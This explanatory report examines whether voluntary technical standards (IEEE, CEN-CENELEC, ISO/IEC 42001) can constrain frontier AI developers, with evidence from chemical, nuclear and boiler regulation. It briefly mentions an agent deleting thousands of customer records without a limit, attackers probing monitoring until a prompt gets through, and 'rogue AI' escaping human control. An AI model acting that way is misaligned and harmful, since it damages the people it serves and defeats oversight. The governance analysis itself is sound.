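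*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* suggests that a system could request a human check when a prediction's uncertainty is high. That helps only if the measure of uncertainty is reliable, since a confidently wrong prediction would never trigger a check. Deliberate attacks make the problem worse because criminals, unlike mechanical faults, can search for gaps in the monitoring, trying hundreds of prompts until one gets through.

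In November 2024, IEEE authorised the working group's follow-on project, now begun, on what to do when a system behaves abnormally in operation. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes capabilities that would help people intervene. This seems more useful for frontier models than a fixed list of faults, but someone still has to define abnormal behaviour. For a mine drone, that might be any departure from its route. A general-purpose model has no single expected course of action, and an unusual action may be what the user asked for.

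### Values and bias

IEEE 7000-2021 covers an earlier stage of the work. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the draft standard as a process for addressing ethical questions from the start of a project through analysis and design. Developers find out what matters to the people affected by a system and turn this into design requirements. If the shop's customers care most about keeping their order history, the requirement might be that the shop can reverse any deletion for 30 days. The standard regulates the process, so two companies could follow it and end up with different safeguards.

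Under IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, developers document how they considered bias over the life of a system. If the shop's agent merges customers who share a surname and address, it will delete more records from communities where several generations live together. A test on the average customer could miss this pattern, so the shop would have to compare error rates between groups.

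Both standards can apply to a frontier model, but the work becomes less specific. The shop knows its customers and the agent's purpose, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider people and uses it cannot list in advance. That developer may leave much of the analysis to the companies that build products with the model.

### What carries over to a frontier model

The requirement for time-stamped logs carries over most easily to AI agents. An agent's inputs are messages and files and its outputs are commands, so a company can record them without understanding how the model works. The rule that a system must identify itself as a machine also carries over, as do the requirements for audit trails and for records of where training data came from, because these depend on what a developer discloses and hardly at all on whether the product has a physical body.

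The scale for users fits language models less well, because the order of difficulty is almost reversed. Level 1 requires a manual that describes how a robot will behave in different circumstances. Such a manual is easy to write for a robot vacuum cleaner, but nobody could write a complete one for a model that answers questions on any subject. Levels 3 and 4 require the system to explain its last action and say what it would do in an imagined situation. These requirements were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021, but any current chatbot will attempt an answer. An assessor could therefore confirm that a chatbot gives explanations without learning whether they are true. To be useful for a frontier model, the test would have to compare the model's predictions about itself with what it later does.

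The drafters knew that neural networks were a problem, and asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but still cannot understand the resulting behaviour. A few years earlier, their lead author, Winfield (2017), had written in *Part 1*, a blog post on autonomous systems and safety, that the problem might be intractable for neural networks, but that developers could avoid it by using other methods. He accepted that this would slow down AI development and almost certainly require regulation. Frontier developers still build their models as neural networks.

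Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing systems that learn is still worthwhile because it exposes the gaps. This is a good argument if the developer publishes the low grades as well as the high ones. They also cite an experiment in which explanations made people too confident in a model, so a higher grade for users does not guarantee that they will judge the system better. More transparency can also conflict with security and privacy.

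IEEE 7001 does not cover artificial general intelligence or the transparency of one system to another. The working group regarded artificial general intelligence as a long-term prospect and expected to update the standard when necessary. The standard does cover the parts of a single system, so it would include several agents inside one product. But if the shop's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the standard does not require either to be transparent to the other.

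Engineers who work on fail-safe design still deal mostly with robots. Farrell and colleagues used 11 case studies in their workshop, including drones, an underwater vehicle and a robot butler. Machine learning was not central in eight of them. They conclude that assuring autonomous systems remains an unsolved problem, even for machines with a much narrower job than a frontier model has.

### The projects closest to frontier risk

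Of IEEE's projects, P3395, *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, addresses AI safety researchers' concerns most directly. Its stated scope covers malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and "rogue AI's". In AI safety, a race usually means that competition leads developers to cut corners, and a rogue AI is one that has escaped human control. The project is supposed to define terms, outline possible applications and set out a strategy for reducing the risks of AI models' behaviour.

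IEEE authorised the project in September 2023. In April 2026 it was still active but had not produced a standard, so developers had nothing to comply with.

The working group has published some of its preparatory thinking in *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), which discusses accountability, privacy, data rights and misuse. The paper gives particular attention to the stability of global infrastructure and the danger that many connected AI components could make the world too dependent on cloud computing. Its example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world. The failure was not caused by AI, but it shows how one error can spread through systems that share a supplier.

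That is a familiar kind of engineering problem, and a standard could reasonably require backups, gradual updates and a second supplier. It is less clear what a standard could require about an AI race. Firms have little reason of their own to follow an externality standard, especially the firms under the most competitive pressure.

IEEE's P3953 is narrower and probably easier to finish. Titled *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, it applies to conversational applications built on large language models, in any industry. It would set criteria and evaluation methods for keeping these applications within their intended use, along with basic measures to protect users' well-being and a path for escalating a crisis. For example, if a user tells a shopping assistant that they want to kill themselves, the application might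 have to stop selling and direct them to a person who can help.

P3953's scope explicitly excludes users who want to commit crimes, such as cyberattacks, making weapons or running disinformation campaigns. An application could therefore meet the future standard and still help someone write malware. There is a practical case for the exclusion, because protecting vulnerable users and resisting hostile ones require different tests and experts. But it leaves malicious use to P3395, whose scope is much vaguer. IEEE authorised P3953 in February 2026, and the project was still active in June.

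P3953 also concentrates on deployment. It describes ways to set limits around a language model in an application, which the company building the application can do without retraining the model. These limits protect the application's users, but they do not apply when someone obtains the same model elsewhere, so a frontier developer would need safeguards in the model too.

IEEE has renewed its Global Initiative around a "Safety First Principle", and its members are working on a report called *Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance*. They want developers to build safety into generative models from the outset instead of reducing the risks afterwards. This aim is sensible and broader than that of P3953, which largely leaves out the training stage. But it will have little practical effect until someone turns it into specific requirements, such as which tests a developer must run during training and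 what results should stop the work.

### What a CertifAIEd mark covers

IEEE also offers certification through a programme called CertifAIEd. Organisations can use it to show that they handle AI responsibly, and individuals can earn a professional certification. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd*, the programme is based on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

A professional certificate is evidence of what a person knows, but it provides little information about their employer's products. An assessment of a particular system is more informative, especially if the assessor publishes which version they examined and what they found. Identifying the version matters a great deal for a frontier model, because the developer may change the model or its safeguards several times a year.

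The four subjects do not include safe failure or resistance to criminal misuse. The shop's agent could have a clear privacy policy, treat all groups of customers equally and have a named manager responsible for it, and still delete 4,000 records because nobody set a limit. A hospital buying an AI system would need to ask for separate evidence on how the system fails, and a frontier developer would need separate tests for whether its model can help an attacker.

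## How can a voluntary document control what a developer does?

IEEE and ISO standards are voluntary, so a developer that gains little from one will usually follow it only if someone else penalizes it for refusing. Others can apply this pressure in seven ways, most of which are still weak for frontier models.

| Route | Who applies the pressure | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in law | Lawmakers and regulators | A fine or a sales ban if the standard is mandatory; otherwise, the work of proving compliance another way |
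| Government purchasing | The agency that is buying | The contract |
| Customer contracts | A company that uses the product | The sale, or damages if the developer promised to comply and didn't |
| Certification | Customers who ask for a certificate | Business that goes to certified rivals |
| Courts | People who sue after an accident | A weaker claim to have taken reasonable care |
| Insurance | Insurers | A higher premium, or no cover |
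| Trade rules | Other governments | A trade dispute, which the country faces and not the developer |

### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

A government can make a standard mandatory by writing it into a regulation. Roberts and Ziosi note that this is common, because it lets regulators use engineers' expertise without writing the specifications themselves. The EU has used a softer method since 1985. Its product laws state only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show another way that it meets the law.

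The AI Act's rule on risk management shows how this works. Software for ranking job applicants falls under employment, one of eight areas in which the Act lists high-risk uses, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Article 9 therefore requires a company that sells such software to run a risk management system throughout the software's life. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but leaves most of the method for managing it open.

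The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to fill that gap. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, logging and human oversight. The risk management standard must cover every element of Article 9 and, where applicable, include objectively verifiable test methods and criteria. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's articles and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

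The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, then wrote a draft, prEN 18228. In May 2026 it went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment. Under this draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the software company would have to:

1. set criteria for how much risk is acceptable;
2. identify hazards, both in normal use and in misuse it can reasonably foresee;
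3. estimate the probability and severity of each harm and compare the result with its criteria;
4. reduce the risks that are too high and check that the measures work;
5. judge the remaining risk as a whole, and keep collecting information once the product is on sale.

One hazard might be that the software marks down people with career gaps, so that parents who took leave miss out on interviews. The company could limit the difference in interview rates between parents and other applicants to 5 percentage points. It would then test the software and correct it if the difference were larger. The draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A competitor that could justify a 10-point limit might therefore follow the same standard with a product that treats parents worse.

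National bodies normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip this vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version.

A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has checked it against the Act and its own request and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law but do not vote or draft. About a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, which gave the committee early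 warning of problems.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the risk management standard as still under development, along with the draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, three months before the EU recognised it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains.

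The presumption covers Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The software company could rely on EN 18286 for that article but would still have to justify its own approach to risk management under Article 9.

A product that is presumed to comply is still subject to the law, and a regulator can still show that the product breaks it. Some manufacturers had hoped that applying harmonised standards and checking compliance themselves would keep a product out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines rejected this reading.

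### What it costs to ignore a European standard

Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. They apply only to breaches of the law, so a company that ignores the standard but meets the law owes nothing. Companies still have a reason to follow the standard, because doing so makes them less uncertain about what a regulator will accept.

If the software company has a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €60 million. Following the standard might cost it €2 million. Using its own method might cost €1 million but add a 5% chance of the maximum fine, which adds an average of €3 million. The company's own method would then cost €4 million in total, so following the standard would be cheaper. If the added chance of a fine were only 1%, the company's own method would cost €1.6 million on average, and ignoring the standard would be cheaper.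 The pressure to follow the standard therefore depends on how likely regulators are to investigate, as well as on the size of the fine.

This pressure does not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU postponed these duties after the standards ran late, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products.

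A standard can also lose its legal support when the law changes. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to remove machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake before it hits someone. The manufacturer can still use the AI Act standards, but according to the article, standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules.

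### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, such as the recruitment software, but not the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI. Providers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, the provider must also evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks, reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

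According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice that providers can use for these duties. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, with input from companies and other groups. A provider can cite the code to show that it complies, but the code does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A provider that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and convince the Commission by other means that it does.

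One of the code's commitments covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must describe the arrangement in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources could make a practical difference, since a safety team without computing power cannot run large tests.

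The report focuses on the measure that assigns responsibilities, because that measure most needed clarification, and adds a detailed checklist. A frontier developer therefore has the law, the code and the guidance on the code to read, none of which came from IEEE, ISO or CEN.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend a division of this kind, in which standards bodies write higher-level rules on process and management for well-established problems, while government AI safety institutes and industry consortia write the more detailed technical specifications. A standard might then require a developer to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and a faster-moving group would specify which tests to use.

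### Buyers, courts and insurers

A city that wants a chatbot for its benefits office could accept bids only from companies certified to a particular standard, without waiting for a legislature to regulate the whole industry. Similar purchasing rules helped spread the software bill of materials. But the city cannot force a developer to bid, so the pressure depends on how much the developer wants the contract.

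Private customers can make the same demand. Roberts and Ziosi describe industries in which a few dominant buyers changed their suppliers' behaviour by insisting on certification. They expect this to be harder in advanced AI. Customers come from every sector, so few have much bargaining power, while a small number of companies supply the most capable models. A hospital that asked a frontier developer to change its release procedure would probably have to accept the developer's usual terms or choose another model.

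Lawsuits can put pressure on developers to follow a voluntary standard, but only after harm has occurred. If a hospital's AI agent deleted a week of surgical appointments, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence. Its lawyer could ask why the developer had no tested way to stop the agent, and cite IEEE 7009 as evidence that competent engineers provide one. The developer could reply that its own method was just as safe. The judge would not have to treat the standard as binding, and might decide that even full compliance was not enough. Courts also consider only the harms that lead to a lawsuit, perhaps years after the developer made the decision in question.

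An insurer could apply pressure earlier by charging less to developers that follow a standard. To set the discount, it would need reason to believe that these developers cause fewer or smaller claims. That is hard to show for a new type of model, and hardest for a rare catastrophe that has never produced a claim.

The World Trade Organization rules that Cihon relied on, which favour international standards, apply to governments. Roberts and Ziosi add that the exceptions are broad and that countries' rules diverge in practice. For example, the Commission's 2025 request allows European standards to build on ISO and IEC texts only if those texts fit the Act's purpose, its definitions and the EU's values. A developer that uses the international standards elsewhere may therefore need different procedures for Europe. Some companies may find it cheaper to apply the European rules everywhere, but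 Roberts and Ziosi consider it very unclear whether this will happen.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

One route is certification, which frontier developers have already begun to use. To get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI work, a company hires an outside certification body. Its auditors read the company's policies and procedures, then interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether employees follow them.

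Auditors check that managers have adopted an AI policy and made particular people responsible for it. The company must assess the risks of its AI work and the effects of its systems on people. It must also explain which of the standard's controls it has left out, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. The ITU notes that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence rules for auditors.

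In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate. Amazon's cloud division had announced one for several named services two months earlier. Roberts and Ziosi also cite Infosys, an Indian IT company, as an early user. The share of frontier developers that hold a certificate is hard to estimate because there is so little public data on adoption. Buyers should also check a certificate's scope, since one for a single cloud service may not cover the model they want.

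The certificate applies to the management system, and a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model. A developer's procedure might say that a committee must block any model that completes more than 20% of a set of test cyberattacks. If the auditors choose three past releases and find the test results and a signed decision for each, the developer could pass the audit. It could also pass with a limit of 60%, or with tests that were too easy, because the standard sets no figure and the auditors do not run the tests. A customer would learn that the developer has a release procedure and follows it, which is useful, but would not learn how much the model can help an attacker.

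*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) explains why standards writers might still prefer to regulate the process. A standard that sets a target for the product leaves the company free to choose its methods, but it can be hard to audit and easy to game. An auditor can verify a process more easily, although the company may complete the required steps without achieving their purpose.

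Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi gave another reason why certifying the organisation may be preferable to certifying a particular model. Large language models change so often that a model's certificate could lose its value soon after the auditor issues it. A certificate for the organisation lasts longer, but only because it does not depend on what any particular model can do.

Most evidence on uptake is testimony, which cannot establish adoption rates. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought companies had adopted few international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 an exception. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents, which is plausible given that Schiff's analysis covers more than 500 AI standards.

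Companies can be reluctant to use one standard and still want guidance. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports from a 2026 summit that some European organisations say they cannot comply effectively with the AI Act without the standards they were promised. American organisations rely on NIST documents while they deal with a patchwork of state laws. Demand seems strongest where a standard would help a company meet an existing legal duty, which fits the European calculation above.

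### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The software company's limit of 5 percentage points is partly a moral choice, because someone has to decide how many parents may unfairly lose an interview so that employers can save time. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this problem in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights.

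Schiff similarly criticizes AI governance in general because legislators, who answer to the public, are passing responsibility to technical bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by those they are supposed to regulate. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards committees are used to settling measurements and proper procedures, and have little tradition of dealing with social questions. A committee may therefore turn a moral question into a technical one. For example, one ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

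Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article for Just Security, argues that companies, rather than standards committees, are making many of these decisions. When standards are late or vague, a company has to work out what the law requires. If its system later harms someone, the court will have little besides the company's own documents to look at, so the company will have helped write the rule the court applies to it.

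Cofone illustrates the harm this can do with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a government agency was in the company's position. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so no external limit required the authority to stop earlier. A standard would have helped only if officials had checked the results against it and acted on what they found.

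Under the test Cofone proposes, a regulator must be able to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The draft risk management standard only partly passes. A regulator could check whether the software company set objective criteria, looked for foreseeable misuse and tested its corrections, but the company would still have chosen the 5-point limit. So finishing the standard would resolve Cofone's complaint about missing procedures but leave much of the complaint about acceptable risk unresolved.

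A committee has good reason to avoid a single figure, because the same standard has to cover recruitment, border control and exam marking, where mistakes have very different consequences. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk.

Values and laws differ between countries too. US officials use a "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a group's selection rate may point to discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If 50 out of 100 men get an interview, the rule would flag a rate of 35 out of 100 for women, but not 40 out of 100. The rule gives employers a clear figure, but one interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard based on it would be illegal in the UK.

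The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies wrote in 1978 for paper tests. Cofone cites them as a case of public bodies supplying the technical content themselves, but argues that they do not fit AI hiring tools well. Public bodies can set a clear number and still fail to keep it up to date.

Defenders of delegation reply that legislators cannot write every technical detail themselves and can still reject a bad result. Delegation is normal. Schiff cites an analysis which found that more than 99% of major US laws passed between 1947 and 2016 left meaningful responsibility to agencies. But agencies are public bodies that answer to elected politicians, so the figure is weaker support for delegating to a private committee.

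Legislators can also refuse to delegate. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let later regulations define terms such as "high-impact". Critics from industry, trade unions and civil society complained that they could not evaluate rules that had not yet been written, and the bill died in 2025.

In the EU, the Commission can reject a standard, and its objections to ISO/IEC 42001 helped to change the European text on quality management. Outside groups also had some influence. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that text from the beginning.

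The European Commission checks a standard against the law, and says it cannot interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. If the law sets no acceptable error rate, the Commission has little basis for rejecting a standard that also sets none. Rejecting a standard also makes companies wait longer for guidance. Hennessy finds in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has several strong ways to intervene in standard-setting, but warns that using them could damage the legitimacy of the European system.

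The most serious value questions would be easier to settle before the standards committee starts work. Cofone recommends that lawyers and engineers draft legal provisions together, so that standards bodies receive clearer instructions. For recruitment software, lawmakers could set a maximum difference in error rates between groups, or at least name the public body that must set it. The committee would then work out how to measure that difference, which is closer to the work its members know.

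## Have voluntary standards made other industries safer?

Some voluntary standards have made industries safer, usually by modest amounts, and the results depend heavily on what happens to companies that ignore them. Cihon's figures for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, show only that firms obtained certificates. Researchers test whether those firms polluted less or injured fewer workers by comparing them with similar firms without certificates. Much of the evidence comes from US chemical plants, because a federal inventory has recorded their toxic emissions since 1987.

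### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those that had nothing to do with it. In the US, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 practices for pollution, process safety, emergency planning and other areas. The codes set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and in principle could comply by using less office paper.

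Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grade. During the programme's first decade, the association expelled no member for falling short. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether such a programme could work through peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practice. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and type in that year.

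The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers and improved more slowly afterwards. Once the programme began, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test of relative emissions that controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

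Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while improving more slowly than companies that had never joined. King and Lenox think membership may have worked as a "smoke screen", because a poor performer benefits when membership makes it look like everyone else.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study covering a longer period, reached a harsher conclusion. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that plants whose owners took part had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. For comparison, pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year.

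The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A different method, which matched participating plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

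A programme would likely reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. In the terms used earlier, *b* is larger for preventing accidents, so a company has more reason to follow good advice about preventing them.

### What outside certification added

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective self-regulation needs coercive pressure from governments or campaign groups, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005 by making third-party certification mandatory. This allowed researchers to test whether the lack of such checks had been the problem.

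Two studies of third-party certification in voluntary programs found no clear improvement in accidents or pollution. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared participating and non-participating plants before and after certification was introduced, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible average effect.

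These results do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are so rare that small changes are hard to detect. But they are evidence against the idea that auditing can make up for a weak standard. For example, a company that sets its own pollution target can pass an audit by choosing an easy one.

The programme still exists, and the trade association is now called the American Chemistry Council. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 45% cut in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, though the council notes that the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%.

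### When safer firms are the ones that join

The American Chemistry Council says that companies in Responsible Care had an employee safety record more than four times better than the US manufacturing average in 2024. Even if this is true, it does not show that the programme made them safer, because chemical plants differ from meatpacking plants and sawmills in many ways, and large companies may have had better safety departments before they joined.

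Researchers call this problem "selection". Suppose ten factories with 4 injuries per 100 workers a year get a safety certificate, and ten with 6 do not. Two years later, the certified factories have 3 injuries per 100 workers and the others have 5. The certified group's rate is 40% lower, but both groups improved by the same amount, so the certificate probably made no difference.

This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in each group instead of the final figures. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. Researchers can also match each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record, or look for something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its safety. Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check, which is one reason estimates for the same programme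 can differ so much.

Selection can also hide a standard's benefit. In Spain, certificates for occupational safety have been more common in sectors with worse accident records, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would make the standard look less useful than it is.

### Certified management standards

Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 prescribes a management system and sets no emissions limit. Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, it usually involves an outside audit, which certified sites repeat every year.

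Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether certified facilities obeyed the law better than uncertified ones. They studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules, of which only 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in violation.

On average, certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time, close to the 12.5% for other facilities. Potoski and Prakash then adjusted the comparison for each facility's estimated likelihood of seeking certification, based on its size, emissions, inspections and earlier violations. After this adjustment, certification cut the time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Facilities with past violations seemed to benefit more than those with perfect records.

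Most of that effect comes from the statistical adjustment, so the result depends on the model being right, but it is plausible. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate. Some violations happen because managers do not know what the law requires, and a management system can correct that. In interviews, managers and regulators also said repeatedly that the external audit discouraged companies from cheating.

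*Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study by the same researchers, found that among more than 3,000 facilities, certified ones also reduced their emissions more than others. Other research on ISO 14001 has had mixed results. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work under weaker laws, since the facilities they studied already faced government inspectors and fines.

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is meant to make production consistent, so any effect on safety is a by-product. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 companies in California. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business.

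*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* examines the same standard across 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% increase in a country's certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in its rate of workplace injuries. At that rate, doubling the number of certificates would correspond to a fall of less than 3%. The link was stronger where laws on workers' rights were weak, which suggests that a private standard can sometimes make up for missing laws. However, national figures cannot show whether the certified firms themselves became safer.

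The best result is for OHSAS 18001, a standard written specifically for workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the study estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%.

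So a management standard can improve safety without setting targets for outcomes. Workplace injuries suit this approach because they happen often enough for managers to notice patterns, and employers bear part of the cost through lost work and insurance. Certification to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 may similarly reduce an AI developer's everyday errors, but the injury studies provide little evidence about rare disasters that mainly harm people outside the company.

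### The boiler code

Steam boilers powered American factories in the 19th century and often exploded. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. After another factory explosion in 1906, the state passed a law in 1907 setting rules for building and inspecting boilers.

Other states began to write their own rules, so a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want a single standard. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association like IEEE, set up a committee to write one, and the first edition was dated 1914.

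The code contained requirements that an inspector could calculate. For a boiler's cylindrical shell, the highest permitted pressure was

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate, *R* the inside radius of the shell and *F* a safety factor of 5 for new boilers. With steel rated at 55,000 pounds per square inch, plates half an inch thick, a joint 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is 22,000/150, or about 147 pounds per square inch. A manufacturer who wanted to sell the boiler for 200 had to use thicker steel or a better joint. Inspectors could also fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak seam would leak without exploding.

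States and cities wrote the boiler code into law. Their chief inspectors formed a national board in 1919, which made it easier for one state to accept a boiler approved in another. Insurers, who had been selling boiler cover since the 1860s, employed many of the inspectors and had to pay if one of them missed a defect.

Explosions became much rarer over the following decades. It is unclear how much the code contributed, because steel and welding improved over the same period and electric motors replaced steam in many factories. No one has a comparison group like King and Lenox's. Still, it is easy to see how the code could prevent an explosion, from the formula to the inspector who could refuse to approve the boiler. ASME supplied the engineering and relied on the states to enforce the code.

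### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every US company that ran a nuclear plant. Before the end of the year, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and to inspect one another.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other companies who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face other executives whose businesses it puts at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

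The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant if this pressure failed. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner that management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

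In his 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judges INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept the comparison with Responsible Care but note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. The industry also had a federal regulator, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

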